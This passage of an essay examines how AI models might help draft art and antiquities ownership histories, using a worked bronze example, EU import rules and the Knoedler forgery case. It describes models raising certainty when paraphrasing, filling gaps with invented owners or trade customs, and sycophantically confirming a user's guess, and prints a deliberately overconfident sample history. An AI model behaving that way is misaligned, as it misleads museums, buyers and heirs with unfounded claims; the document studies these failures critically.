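An exception covers objects that left their country of origin before 24 April 1972, when the UNESCO convention came into force, and those whose country of origin nobody can reliably determine. The importer may then show lawful export from the last country where the object spent more than five years, which for this bronze would be the United Kingdom. The 1968 catalogue page would show that the bronze had left before the 1972 cutoff, whereas the 1974 invoice is about two years too late to show this. The cutoff gives the owner much the same reason to want the page to be about this bronze as the museum's 1970 threshold does.

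Importers do not usually need to provide a full chain of owners. Under the Commission's guidance, they need only provide the part of the history that bears on lawful export. But if the country of origin had no system of export permits at the time, the implementing rules call for as many kinds of evidence as possible, including the ownership history.

An owner is safer admitting a gap in an object's history than filling it with false information, although the gap may still stop the import. The guidance warns that an archaeological object with no account of its whereabouts could well have been stolen or secretly excavated. But if an authority refuses a licence only because the evidence is thin, and has no grounds to suspect a crime, it has no reason to seize the object. If it grants a licence based on false information, it can revoke the licence, and member states must set penalties for false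 statements.

One of the guidance's fictional cases closely resembles the example file. An heir wants to import a Chinese porcelain dish from his parents' collection in Switzerland. He has a 1989 invoice for a "Turquoise Dish, China", with no photograph, and a 2005 insurance policy for a "collection of Chinese art objects", with no list. The European Commission replies that such papers can count as evidence, but their value is "significantly diminished" if nobody can identify the object from them. It recommends finding more evidence, such as a specialist's statement that China historically exported dishes of this type.

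The same heir points out that he cannot honestly sign the declaration, because he doesn't know when the dish left China. The form requires a plain statement of fact, with no option to say "probably". An assistant that helps with the form should explain this and should not offer a likely date to make the form easier to sign. The guidance is not binding, and an authority might treat a real dish differently.

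### Two texts from the same papers

This text for the bronze keeps the doubts visible. The full stops in the first paragraph mark transfers that nobody has documented.

> The present owner's grandfather probably bought the figure in 1974, though the invoice to him from that year is for a figure 22 cm high and this one is 24 cm high. The present owner's family probably had it by 2003, before it went to the present owner, but the 2003 insurance list has not yet been checked against the figure. Nobody has established where the figure was before 1974, or when it left South Asia. Two other papers may not concern this figure. An undated family note reads "bought in London before the war" and names no object. A page from a 1968 London sale catalogue lists lot 112 as "a bronze figure of a deity, 9½ in.", which would fit many bronzes.

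The next text uses the same papers and reads much better. Bold type marks each place where it claims more than they do.

> **A London collector** bought **the figure** before **the Second World War** and **kept it until 1968**, when **it was lot 112** in a London sale. **A dealer bought it there** and **sold it in 1974** to the present owner's grandfather. **It has remained in the family ever since.**

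| Claim | What the papers support |
|---|---|
| "A London collector" | The note gives no buyer, and London is only where the purchase took place |
| "the figure" | The note names no object |
| "the Second World War" | The note has "the war" |
| "kept it until 1968" | No paper covers the years in between |
| "it was lot 112" | The description fits this bronze and many others |
| "A dealer bought it there" | The page gives no buyer and does not show that the lot sold |
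| "sold it in 1974" | Nothing connects the seller on the invoice with the 1968 sale, and the invoice is for a figure 2 cm shorter |
| "It has remained in the family ever since" | The family has the figure now and may have had it in 2003 |

Those 48 words contain eight additions, but none is an invented name, so a curator searching for hallucinated collectors or galleries would find nothing wrong. The text would also meet both the 1970 threshold and the EU's 1972 date, while the careful version would meet neither.

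Some of the additions come from grammar. The grandmother's note has a verb but no subject, so whoever turns it into a full sentence has to supply a buyer. Other additions come from putting the papers in date order, which makes them all seem to describe the same object. Words like "kept" and "remained" then fill in the years between the papers.

Adding a dealer resolves the conflict between the grandmother's note and the 1974 invoice, because an earlier collector could have owned the bronze first and a dealer could then have sold it on. This explanation may be right, but the only support for it is that it makes the two records consistent.

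The smooth text also puts everything in one narrator's voice, although the papers come from a grandmother, a cataloguer, a seller and somebody at an insurance firm or in the family, who knew different things and had different reasons for writing them down. As a result, the grandmother's partial memory sounds as reliable as the seller's invoice. The careful text cites the paper behind each claim.

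A text like this can later serve as evidence. In another of the guidance's cases, a man wants to import a wooden mask from Gabon that he bought in London in 2011. The auction catalogue placed it in the collection of a couple in New York who had "acquired [it] before 1958 through inheritance". He has no information from the previous owners. The Commission answers that an authority could accept the date if the catalogue identifies the mask well enough. A line printed in 2011 would then help to prove where the mask was in 1958. If somebody had composed that line as freely as the smooth text about the bronze, the authority could not easily tell.

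### Four links at 80%

Most of the additions in the smooth text are reasonable guesses when taken singly, which makes the whole easy to believe. But a chain of owners is correct only if every link in it is correct. Suppose a history has four links, each 80% likely to be true, and that the links are independent, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more or less likely. The chance that all four are true is

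0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

If each link in a four-link ownership history is 80% likely to be correct, and the links are independent, the whole history has about a 41% chance of being correct. With ten such links, the chance falls to about 11%. For a four-link history to have an 80% chance of being correct, each link would have to be about 95% likely.

This doesn't show in the prose. Even a writer who puts "probably" before each of the four owners can mislead, because readers will tend to conclude that the whole history is probably right. The writer would have to add that the chance of all four being correct is below 50%, and provenance texts don't normally include such a sentence.

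Links in a real history are seldom independent. The chance that the whole history is right could be as high as 80% if all four links rest on one dealer's letter and so may be true or false together, or as low as 20% if the errors never occur together. The 41% figure therefore illustrates how doubts accumulate, and an assistant should not print it beside a real history as a measured probability.

A chain also cannot be more likely to be true than its least likely link. With 40 possible bronzes, as assumed earlier, there is a 2.5% chance that the family's figure is lot 112, so the smooth text has at most a 2.5% chance of being true.

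To meet the 1970 threshold, the museum needs only one good reason to believe that the bronze had left South Asia by then. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the grandmother's note concerns this bronze and, independently, a 2.5% chance that the catalogue page does. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (0.8 × 0.975), or 22%. The smooth text is true only if both do, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.025, or 0.5%. By joining the papers into one story, the writer replaces a weak but honest case with one that is almost certainly false.

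### What models do to "possibly"

A careful draft depends on small words such as "probably", and language models often lose them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reword single sentences whose meaning had to stay the same. They used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge such as "suggests". Another model then compared each original with its reworded version, without being told which was which, and judged which expressed more certainty.

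When the models paraphrased the scientific findings, they changed the level of certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. They changed it less often in the radiology sentences, in 12.5% to 38.3% of cases across paraphrasing and simplifying for patients. Most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had offered lung disease as a possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and the model stated it as the cause.

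The requested style made a large difference. When Belem and colleagues asked for scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times*, two of the models changed how certain the findings sounded about 75% of the time. Those models reproduced habits of science journalism, including verbs such as "discovered". An owner who asks for a history "in the style of an auction catalogue" could easily get the same effect, since catalogues are also written confidently. The experiment did not include catalogues, however.

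A Claude 4.5 model had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Five rewrites is not many for a provenance text, since the owner may ask for a shorter version and then a more formal one, and a dealer and an auction house may each adapt it after that. The sellers of the Gilgamesh tablet turned a doubtful history into a "clear" one by hand in fewer than five steps.

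Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it. People also do this, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of scientific findings were stated more strongly as they passed between human writers in different media. There is also some doubt about the measurements, because the 129 people who checked a sample of the pairs often disagreed about which sentence was more certain, though the judging model matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did. Some of the five models were small, and a leading assistant might do better.

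A newer model might do worse. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The tested models are now old, so the trend may not have continued.

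Neither study used ownership histories or tested whether a model preserves a gap in time. Gaps are probably harder to preserve than hedges, because a hedge is a word the model can copy, while a gap may be marked only by a full stop in a provenance text and may not be marked at all in the owner's notes. This is a good reason to give each gap its own sentence, as the careful text does with the years before 1974. The assistant can then compare its draft with the notes and list any hedge or gap it dropped.

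### "Private collection, Switzerland"

Some stock phrases hide gaps in an ownership history. A history might begin "private collection, Switzerland, 1960s", which gives a place and a decade and suggests that the owner could be named.

The Blanton Museum of Art tells its cataloguers to write "Private Collection" if they do not know the collector's name, or if they know it but the collector wants to remain anonymous. Both uses are reasonable, but a reader of the finished record cannot tell which one applies.

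The trade has good reasons for the second use. Collectors may not want burglars, relatives or tax officials to know what they own, and a dealer may not want competitors to approach a client. Art market representatives gave the Commission an example of such privacy in the case of the Chinese dish. The heir's parents bought from galleries and at public auctions, and many experts knew of their collection, but they were "very private persons" who seldom lent anything. Few catalogues mention the collection as a result, so a true history of the dish would contain as little detail as a false one.

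Critics reply that the formula is easy to write and that nobody can check it. The false history of the Metropolitan Museum's gilded coffin used it. Rother and colleagues add that auction houses now publish detailed histories for works that the Nazis may have looted, particularly Western oil paintings, but offer little or nothing for other kinds of object. A vague line about a South Asian bronze would therefore look normal, even if someone wrote it to hide something.

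The critics seem to have the better argument about objects whose lawful export depends on the missing owner. Privacy is a reason to keep a name out of a printed catalogue, but not to withhold it from a museum or a licensing authority. Under the European Commission's implementing rules, normally only the authorities and the importer can see the papers in the EU's import system, so an importer could name the Swiss collector there without telling the public.

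An assistant can make the formula more honest by asking whether the user knows who the owner was. If so, the text could read "private collection, Switzerland, by 1965 (name withheld at the owner's request)". If not, it could read "according to the seller, in Switzerland in the 1960s; owner unknown". A dishonest seller could lie in the longer wording too, but a buyer could then test the claim by asking for the name in confidence.

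The assistant should never introduce the phrase "private collection" itself. If it adds the phrase to fill a gap between two dated documents, it has invented an unnamed owner.

### Three grades of drafting

"Drafting a chain of owners" covers three requests that deserve different answers.

A user may supply the evidence and want a text that follows it, which is close to organising facts the user already has. The careful text for the bronze is an example. It gives a source for each owner, includes a sentence about the unknown years, and keeps papers that may concern another object out of the chain. Calling this kind of help risky seems too strict as long as the assistant keeps to those conditions, because an owner who gets no help will still write something, and it may well resemble the smooth version.

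The Kunstmuseum Bern, in Switzerland, has published many ownership histories with gaps, though owners may worry that nobody will accept such a text. The museum inherited much of the estate of Cornelius Gurlitt, whose father had dealt in art for the Nazis, and researched 1,661 works. It could not settle the whole ownership history between 1933 and 1945 for about 84% of them. According to Rother and colleagues, the museum still posted the histories online, with a date on each one and a footnoted source for every event. They are less keen on the coloured dots the museum uses to sum up its findings, because a single dot can oversimplify a complicated history.

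The second request is for a draft with the gaps filled. It may sound innocent, since a user might only ask the assistant to "make it flow" or explain that the museum prefers a continuous history. The assistant could fill a gap without naming anybody, as the smooth text did with "kept it until 1968". Suggesting particular names raises further problems, but the transfer is unsupported even without them. The rule is right in this case, and the assistant should keep the gap and explain why. It can still improve the rest of the prose.

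Sometimes the user fills a gap in the chain. If the present owner remembers being told that their grandfather bought the bronze from a neighbour, the text can include this with the words "according to the present owner". The attribution has to stay in the sentence, because a footnote is easy to lose.

The third request is for a supporting document. An assistant should not make a 1974 invoice or a letter in the grandmother's name, however sure the user is of the facts. The hardest case is an honest owner who has lost the real invoice and wants to recreate it. The next owner would have no reason to doubt that a good replica dated from 1974. The assistant can instead help the owner write a statement, under their own name and today's date, describing what they remember of the lost invoice.

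Witness statements need similar care. The Commission's guidance describes an heir whose uncle in Miami left him a Mayan medallion with no papers. The uncle's friends remember seeing it in his library since the 1980s. Their sworn declarations could count as evidence if they are formal enough to make the signers legally responsible. An assistant can explain to the heir what a declaration has to contain, but the friends should describe what they saw in their own words. If three of them sign the same paragraph from a chatbot, the authority does not have three independent accounts.

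## Suggesting likely previous holders

The smooth text about the bronze began with an unnamed London collector. An owner who finds that too vague may ask the assistant who the collector was. Under the proposed rule, any answer counts as risky, but provenance researchers constantly ask themselves this kind of question because without a name they often don't know which records to search.

### What a name is good for

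Archives usually file papers under the people who kept them. A researcher who knows only that a marble head was in Rome around 1910 has almost nowhere to start, but if she suspects that John Marshall handled it, she can search his records. Marshall was the Metropolitan Museum's buyer in Rome from 1906 to 1928. He left 1,674 photographs, with notes on who had offered him each object, when and at what price. A research project has put them online.

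*Said To Be From…* (Thompson, 2023) uses Marshall's papers to investigate a head of Zeus that the museum labels "said to be from Rome". Marshall noted in November 1913 that he had bought it from a dealer called Mariani for 15,000 lire. His photographs also include two other heads that Mariani offered with the Zeus, one of them almost identical to it. Nobody knows where those two are now, and the museum's record doesn't mention them.

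The records of one artwork may also lead to those of another because, as Rother and colleagues point out, the histories of artworks cross whenever works share a gallery, a house or a sale.

Heirs seeking looted art often start with an owner's name and look for the object, and the search tools for Nazi-era records support this kind of search. Their legal claims can also depend on who owned the work. In a New York lawsuit summarised by the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, Philippe Maestracci alleges that his grandfather, Oscar Stettiner, was the rightful owner of the disputed work. If somebody else owned it, Maestracci has no claim through his grandfather.

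### From a gap to a test

The imaginary painting used earlier to explain punctuation was with a private collector in Vienna by 1936 and with a Zurich dealer in 1947. A researcher might approach the years between like this:

1. She writes down the last known holder before the gap, the first one after it, and the dates and places of both.
2. She works out what any holder in between must have in common. They were alive or in business at some point in those eleven years, and the painting could have reached Zurich from them.
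3. She lists people and firms who fit, and notes whether each has a known connection with this painting or only with paintings like it.
4. For each candidate, she picks a record that ought to mention the painting if they had it, and decides in advance what would rule them out.
5. She checks the records and writes down the failures as well as the successes.

The fourth step matters most. If a Viennese dealer's stock book is complete for those years and does not list the painting, the dealer can probably be ruled out. If the volumes for 1938 to 1945 are missing, the dealer remains untested, and the gap is not evidence that the dealer held the painting. Researchers should be wary of a candidate who supposedly paid cash and kept no papers, because such a candidate can never be ruled out.

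Archaeologists call the general approach "multiple working hypotheses". *Material Evidence* (2014), a collection on how archaeologists reason, has a part on this approach and strategies of elimination. Every name on the list is a conjectured link until a search finds evidence specific to the painting.

A language model can help with the third step, but it will tend to suggest people who have been written about. Antique Dealers Blog describes a London dealer named Cutter, apparently very important in his day but now little known, whose shop near the British Museum supplied the museum with natural history and ethnographic objects from the late 1860s to about 1900. If asked for likely London dealers of that period, a model would probably name someone more famous, although a dealer's fame is a poor guide to whether he had a particular object.

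### The scale and the houses of cards

Scholars of antiquities have argued over how to tell a sound hypothesis about an object's past from an unsound one. They mainly dispute find-spots, the places where objects came out of the ground, but proposed owners raise the same problem.

It began with Chippindale and Gill (2000), in *Material consequences of contemporary classical collecting*, who studied seven well-known collections and exhibitions. They graded each object by what its catalogue said about the find-spot. Here are the results for the 273 objects they counted in the collection of George Ortiz:

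| Find-spot in the catalogue | Counts as | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Some indication | 32 |
| "Said to be" | Some indication | 125 |
| "Probably" | Some indication | 2 |
| "Possibly" | Some indication | 0 |
| Unstated | No indication | 78 |
| Inferred from similar objects | No indication | 36 |

Nearly 60% of the objects had some indication of a find-spot. Without the ones that were only "said to be" from somewhere, the share drops to 12%.

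A second scale graded objects by when they were first known to exist above ground. Chippindale and Gill looked at 44 pieces from a single collection in one exhibition. The catalogue gave a named or probable find-spot for 32 of them, but 40 of the 44 had no recorded history before the exhibition, so it is hard to see how anyone could have checked most of those find-spots.

Marlowe (2016), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Provenance*, objected that the find-spot scale legitimises some of the most intellectually harmful habits of dealers and curators, and fails to separate responsible hypotheses from mere "houses of cards". Her main complaint about "said to be", as Thompson explains it, is that the phrase makes a claim sound more certain than it is without recording who made it or in what circumstances. Marlowe wants museums to describe all the available evidence and the reasoning behind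 each attribution.

Gill conceded part of this in *Thinking About Collecting Histories*. He wrote that published histories cannot always support a find-spot, and that if the scale had been too generous, the real situation was even more alarming than he and Chippindale had described. He summed up Marlowe's conclusion in much the same way on his blog, Looting Matters. He also agreed that the authority behind a statement matters, and gave the example of a group of marble statues of Castor and Pollux on loan to the Metropolitan Museum. Dealers had said the statues came from Sidon in Lebanon, but papers from the archives of two other dealers place them in Syria.

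However, Gill defended having several grades. Marlowe divides antiquities into "grounded" ones, with a secure archaeological find-spot, and "ungrounded" ones. Gill asked how this would classify a bronze head that has no excavation record but was reportedly found in Suffolk and seems to belong with other bronzes from one small Roman town there. He also argued that counting and publicising weak histories had changed what museums do. The history of a vase in Minneapolis listed a Swiss and an English private collection. Researchers linked these to the dealers Giacomo Medici and Robin Symes, and the vase went back to Italy.

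Gill seems right that a scale is useful for surveying hundreds of catalogue entries, where nobody can examine the reasoning behind each one. For a single object, Marlowe has the stronger case, because a grade records how confident the wording is, and a language model can write "probably" in front of any name.

One of Thompson's examples is an identification that depends on several uncertain assumptions. The Metropolitan Museum owns a Greek gravestone with a broken inscription that preserves "Me", which some scholars have read as Megakles, a name from a powerful Athenian family. This reading requires that the inscribed base belongs to the gravestone, that the letters begin a name, and that the name is Megakles. Thompson can find little reason to connect the base with the stone except that dealers told Marshall, the owner at the time, that they belonged together. Marshall had offered dealers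 £10 for each further letter. He told the museum that a stone of this kind would fetch at most £5,000 without an inscription, and it paid him £8,000.

Thompson also made a mistake of her own. She connected a dealer's 1913 sale with this gravestone, and a colleague pointed out that the sale almost certainly involved a different one. She left the error in place and added a dated correction. Her guess was still responsible, because she had cited the document behind it and others could check it.

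A hypothesis about a previous holder is responsible if it meets these conditions:

- It states who proposed the name and why, and whether the reason concerns this object or only objects like it.
- It names a record that could rule the candidate out.
- It appears alongside its rivals, including the possibility that the true holder is on nobody's list.
- It stays out of the provenance text until evidence specific to the object supports it.
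- If a test fails, the researcher records the failure and reconsiders whatever led to the name.

### Ossorio, then Herbert

Between 1994 and 2008, the Knoedler gallery in New York sold 32 forged paintings that a Long Island dealer, Glafira Rosales, had supplied as works by Mark Rothko, Jackson Pollock and their contemporaries. *De Sole et al v. Knoedler Gallery, LLC et al* (Gardephe, 2015), the judge's opinion in a lawsuit by two groups of buyers, traces how the paintings' claimed ownership history developed. The judge was deciding whether the case should go to trial and had to read disputed evidence in the buyers' favour, so he made no finding about what anyone at the gallery believed.

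Most of the paintings supposedly came from a collector known only as "Mr. X". In June 1998 Ann Freedman, the gallery's president, asked Rosales for more about him. Rosales described a European émigré in Mexico who had bought directly from the artists on business trips. She said he had corresponded with them, but that the letters had been thrown away after his death. She also listed more works in the collection, and Freedman asked whether it included a Pollock. By early August, Rosales had reported that it did.

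The gallery still needed to explain how an unknown businessman had met so many famous painters. By January 2000 its explanation was Alfonso Ossorio, an artist close to several of them. Freedman first testified that Rosales had brought up Ossorio's name, but later said that she and the gallery had "surmised" his involvement. Rosales then confirmed that Mr. X's family had known Ossorio well and that Mr. X had bought through him.

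The gallery began researching Ossorio around 2001 and found nothing to connect him with the paintings. In late 2001 it nevertheless sold a "Pollock" for $2 million with his name in the provenance. The sale was conditional on a favourable review by the International Foundation for Art Research (IFAR). In October 2003 IFAR reported that it had found no document linking the painting to Pollock or Ossorio, and that the materials differed disturbingly from those of a known Pollock of the same year. The buyer got his money back. A researcher whom Freedman sent to Ossorio's archives also concluded that Ossorio had not been the adviser.

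Freedman pressed Rosales again, and the next month Rosales said the adviser had been David Herbert. Herbert was a dealer who had died, and according to Art@Law he had been the long-time companion of the gallery employee who introduced Rosales to Freedman. The gallery searched archives relating to Herbert and found no connection with the paintings either. It never told IFAR about the new name.

In December 2004 the De Sole family paid $8.3 million for a "Rothko" that the gallery had bought from Rosales for $950,000. The gallery had earlier listed Ossorio in the painting's provenance. In a letter to the family, Freedman stated as fact that the original owners had acquired it from the artist on Herbert's advice.

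By October 2008 a laboratory had found that two "Motherwells" contained pigments that did not exist until ten years after the paintings' supposed dates. At a meeting on 7 November, the employee remarked that Herbert and Ossorio had been close friends, and he and Rosales suggested that Mr. X might have met one through the other. The suggestion became part of the ownership history the next day, when Rosales signed a statement saying that Ossorio had advised Mr. X in the early years and that Herbert had gradually taken over after 1951.

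When Ossorio's name failed, the gallery should have doubted the person who had confirmed it, but she was also the source of Herbert's name. Good researchers do replace failed hypotheses, and the gallery searched archives for both names. But it also put each name into its sales documents although its research had found no support for it. Freedman argued that there was no evidence she meant to deceive anyone. The judge let the fraud claims against her and the gallery proceed, and Grossman LLP's *Knoedler Defendants Settle With Another Group of Plaintiffs* lists the shifting stories among his reasons. Rosales had pleaded guilty in 2013.

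Masurovsky uses the case in an imaginary dialogue between a provenance researcher and a lawyer whose clients buy art with "plausible" histories. The lawyer eventually admits that fictions are plausible too. Ossorio and Herbert were plausible because they were real people who knew the right artists, and a language model can suggest people like that for almost any object. If an owner guesses that a certain dealer handled a bronze and asks a few messages later who handled it, the assistant may also do what Rosales did and repeat the guess as though confirming it.

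### Ten candidates and a coincidence

Even an honest search can produce a convincing wrong name if it covers enough people. Suppose the owner of the bronze lists ten London dealers whose stock books survive. In each book, there is a 10% chance of an entry that fits the bronze by coincidence, such as "bronze deity, 9½ in." in the right decade. If the books are independent, the chance that at least one has such an entry is

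1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So even if none of the ten dealers ever had the bronze, the owner has a 65% chance of finding one who seems to have had it. An assistant can suggest fifty dealers as easily as ten, and with fifty the chance is over 99%.

A match is still worth something. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the ten really had the bronze, that each is equally likely, and that the right dealer's book would certainly contain a matching entry. Each dealer then starts with a 5% chance of being the right one. If the first book the owner opens has a match, the chance that this is the right dealer is

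0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.34

An owner who stops there is about twice as likely to be wrong as right. If the owner checks the other nine books and finds no match, the chance of being right rises to 50%, which is still too low to justify an entry in a provenance text.

A matching stock number on the base of the figure would, like a lot label, be stronger evidence. If it cut the chance of a coincidental match in each book to 1%, a match in the first book would be right about 84% of the time. All these inputs are invented, and real stock books are not independent, because dealers sold to one another and the same bronze could appear in several books.

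The reader of a result needs to know how many candidates the researcher checked. A London dealer's stock book that lists a bronze of the right size is weaker evidence if the assistant searched forty stock books to find it. If an assistant runs the search, it should report how many names it tried and which records it could not check.

### Who a wrong name hurts

Herbert's name appeared on the invoice for a forged de Kooning in 2007, with a note that he had often acted for the artist. He was dead by then. Naming a dead dealer is convenient for a forger and unfair to the dealer, because the dealer can't deny the claim.

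The damage can be worse with art that the Nazis may have looted. Suggesting that a dealer had a painting in Paris in 1942 is close to accusing him of trading in stolen property, and his grandchildren may read the accusation online. Wrongly suggesting that a persecuted family owned the painting can lead their heirs into an expensive claim, while the family that did own it may not hear of it or may come forward after a museum has settled with the wrong people.

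An assistant should still share a well-supported name, since heirs may have no other way to find out. It should treat a weakly supported name only as a note on which archive to try, and tell the user not to publish it or write to the family as if it were established.

### Two questions about the bronze

The owner of the bronze might ask, "Which London dealers' records should I check?" The assistant should first ask for the seller's name on the 1974 invoice, which the owner has still not copied out. It can then search for surviving records of that seller and suggest directories of dealers in Asian art. If it adds other dealers, it should explain that it chose them because they sold similar objects and their records survive, without implying that any of them had the bronze.

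"Who could have owned it before 1970?" is a more dangerous question. An assistant might suggest Hewett, the well-known London dealer named on Crowley's forged invoices, though hundreds of other people could also have owned the bronze. The owner might then write to the museum that it "possibly" passed through Hewett's hands, using his name as the forger did but without meaning to deceive.

The date in the question makes this worse. It comes from the museum's 1970 threshold, so it asks only for holders who would help the bronze qualify. The assistant should include the possibility that the figure had not left South Asia by then. This answer would remain research:

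| Possible holder before 1970 | Reason to consider them | Where to look | What would rule them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller on the 1974 invoice | The invoice may be for this figure, despite the 2 cm difference | The seller's stock book | The seller acquired the figure after 1970, or sold the grandfather a different one |
| Whoever put lot 112 up for sale in 1968 | The height fits, as it would for many bronzes | The auctioneer's books and the complete catalogue | A photograph shows a different bronze |
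| The buyer in the grandmother's note | The note was among the family's papers | Family letters, and where the note was found | The note concerns another object |
| A temple, family or dealer in South Asia | No paper establishes that the figure had left by 1970 | Old photographs of temple collections, and registers of stolen works | A reliable record places the figure elsewhere throughout the 1960s |

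Below the table, the assistant should say that the true holder may be someone not listed and that none of these entries belongs in the provenance text yet. Each row identifies a possible holder by a role in a document or by a place, so the owner has no new name to copy into a letter. If the invoice turns out to name the seller, that name will have come from a source rather than from the assistant.

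The owner will probably ask which of the four is most likely. The assistant can recommend starting with the seller, because one phone call or archive request might settle that row, while searching for temple photographs could take months. It should explain that how quickly a candidate can be checked has no bearing on who owned the bronze.

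## Reconciling inconsistent documents

The grandmother's note records a purchase in London "before the war", but the invoice to the grandfather dates from 1974. The bronze is 24 cm high, and the owner reports that the invoice gives 22 cm. A museum will notice both differences, so the owner may ask an assistant to explain them before sending the papers. Historians routinely explain such differences, but the proposed rule treats an assistant's help with this as risky. A conflict between two papers is itself evidence, because something must have caused it.

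### Why papers disagree

Documents usually conflict because somebody measured or copied something wrongly, the documents concern two different objects, or one of them is false.

Mistakes can last a long time. The Frame Blog's *The clue is in the frame* (2016) describes a painting of the crossing of the Red Sea whose frame had a plate naming Nicolas Poussin. Poussin painted the subject only once, and that picture had been in Melbourne since 1948, so the plate had to be wrong. The owners had found that a copy of Poussin's picture appeared in a 1773 sale in England under another painter's name, and a framemaker's label placed their painting in London just after that sale. The plate may have been an honest mistake. Art UK's *Gaps and how to fill them* warns that the title on a frame may be out of date or even come from a different picture.

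Confusing two objects can do more harm. In 1938 Nora Stiasny, a Jewish woman in Vienna, was forced to sell a landscape by Gustav Klimt. Austria gave her heirs *Apple Tree II* in 2001, believing it was the painting she had sold, but experts later concluded that she had most likely sold *Roses under Trees*, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Holocaust victim's heirs to pay Austria after mix-up over returned Klimt*. *Roses under Trees* shows an orchard, and Finestre sull'Arte reports that catalogues for a time called it *The Apple Tree*. A record of a Klimt apple tree could therefore have referred to either painting.

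DW's *The turbulent history of Klimt's Nazi-seized works* reports that the researcher Monika Mayer had raised questions that went unheard. In 2015 the heirs of another family, the Lederers, claimed *Apple Tree II*, and Austria's Commission for Provenance Research asked Mayer and a Klimt specialist to investigate. They identified the mistake two years later. A purchase receipt in Paris also helped explain where Stiasny's painting had gone. It had spent years behind a sofa in Frankfurt before a Zurich gallery sold it in 1980.

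France returned *Roses under Trees* to Stiasny's heirs on 23 March 2022, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Restitution du tableau de Gustav Klimt Rosiers sous les arbres*. By then the heirs had sold the other painting, which now belongs to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, according to The Art Newspaper's *After major Klimt restitution by France, another work still vexes Vienna*.

A conflict can also expose a false document, as the inconsistencies in Crowley's figures and invoices did. But genuine papers that a family has collected over several decades often conflict too. A careful forger will make the papers agree, so a file without conflicts is not necessarily genuine. Antique Trader's *Solving Provenance Mystery* advises buyers to verify original documents, since some of the best forgers also forge the provenance.

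### Weighing the two heights

A historian might approach a conflict like this:

1. Write down the exact words or figures that disagree, and check that they really do.
2. List the possible explanations, including the dull ones and the unwelcome ones.
3. Work out what else should be true if each explanation is right.
4. Look for a paper or a measurement that would fit one explanation and not the others.

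For the height of the bronze, the list might look like this:

| Explanation for the 22 cm | What else should be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The owner misread the invoice | The invoice gives 24 cm | Read it again |
| The seller left out the base | The figure is 22 cm high without its base | Measure it both ways |
| Somebody added the base after 1974 | The base is newer than the invoice | Ask a conservator |
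| The seller misread a ruler by an inch | The seller's records give 8½ in., which is 21.6 cm | Find the stock book |
| The invoice is for another bronze | Its description does not fit this figure, or the family once had two | Compare the invoice and the insurance list with the figure |
| The invoice is false | The seller has no record of the sale, or was not in business in 1974 | Examine the original and check trade directories |

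The owner can do the first two checks in five minutes. The Saint Louis Art Museum describes physical examination of the object as part of provenance research, and here measuring the bronze may be more useful than searching another archive. Any certificate that came with the bronze could also help, because RICS notes that such certificates often list dimensions.

If the figure is 22 cm high without its base, the seller may have left the base out of the measurement, or somebody may have added the base after 1974. If the figure had no base in 1968, it was only 22 cm high and does not fit lot 112 on the 1968 catalogue page, since that lot was about 24 cm. An owner who settles for "it must be the base" may therefore have explained the invoice in a way that rules out the catalogue page.

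The most likely explanation may also be wrong. Suppose the owner gives a 35% chance to the missing base, 25% to another bronze, and 10% to each of the other four explanations. The missing base is then the best guess, but there is a 65% chance that something else caused the difference.

### Weighing the two dates

The two dates may not conflict. The grandmother's note is undated, and if she wrote it after the Falklands War of 1982, she could have meant that a purchase in 1974 was "before the war". Most British families probably wouldn't use the phrase that way, and somebody who remembers when she wrote the note could rule it out.

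If she did mean the Second World War, the note may still concern another object or an earlier owner's purchase. The family may also have owned the bronze before the war, sold it, and bought it back in 1974. A 1938 photograph of the family's sitting room could support this buyback, while a letter from the seller about the bronze's past could support the explanation that an earlier owner bought it.

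The note may also be fake. It helps the bronze meet the 1970 threshold and the invoice doesn't, so someone fabricating evidence for a museum would have more reason to fake the note. This is a weak argument for trusting the invoice, though, because Crowley dated his forged invoices 1976.

### Two answers for the owner

An assistant could leave the conflict standing:

> The note and the invoice may describe different purchases, and nothing in the file shows which one concerns your bronze. The note doesn't name an object. You say the invoice gives a height of 22 cm, but your figure is 24 cm high. The seller may have measured it without the base, or may have sold your grandfather a different bronze. It would help to check the invoice for a description and measure the figure with and without its base. If you write to the museum before this is settled, I suggest sending both papers and pointing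 out that they disagree.

Or it could give the owner an explanation that suits a sale:

> Your papers fit together well. An earlier collector bought the bronze in London before the war, as your grandmother recorded, and your grandfather acquired it in 1974. Dealers of the period usually measured figures without the base, which explains the small difference in height. The bronze therefore left South Asia long before 1970.

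The sale-friendly answer gives some possible explanations and omits the rest. It also accounts for the missing base with a trade custom that the assistant invented.

One way to detect this bias is to imagine that the user is buying the bronze and wants to know whether to rely on the papers. The assistant would then probably warn that the invoice may be for another figure and that the note proves nothing. Its assessment should be the same in both cases because the papers are the same.

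The rule is too broad because it treats both answers as reconciling inconsistent documents. The careful answer adds no owner or date to the bronze's history and gives its owner something to check. The risk comes from choosing an explanation without evidence that favours it.

### When the model wants to agree

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to adopt the conclusion the user prefers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats one form of it as giving a user's assertion more weight than it deserves as evidence. This view is useful for family papers, because the owner's word is good evidence of where the note was kept but poor evidence of how a seller measured a bronze in 1974.

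A user may be right, so agreeing with them is not always sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorsed something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite such agreement, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models.

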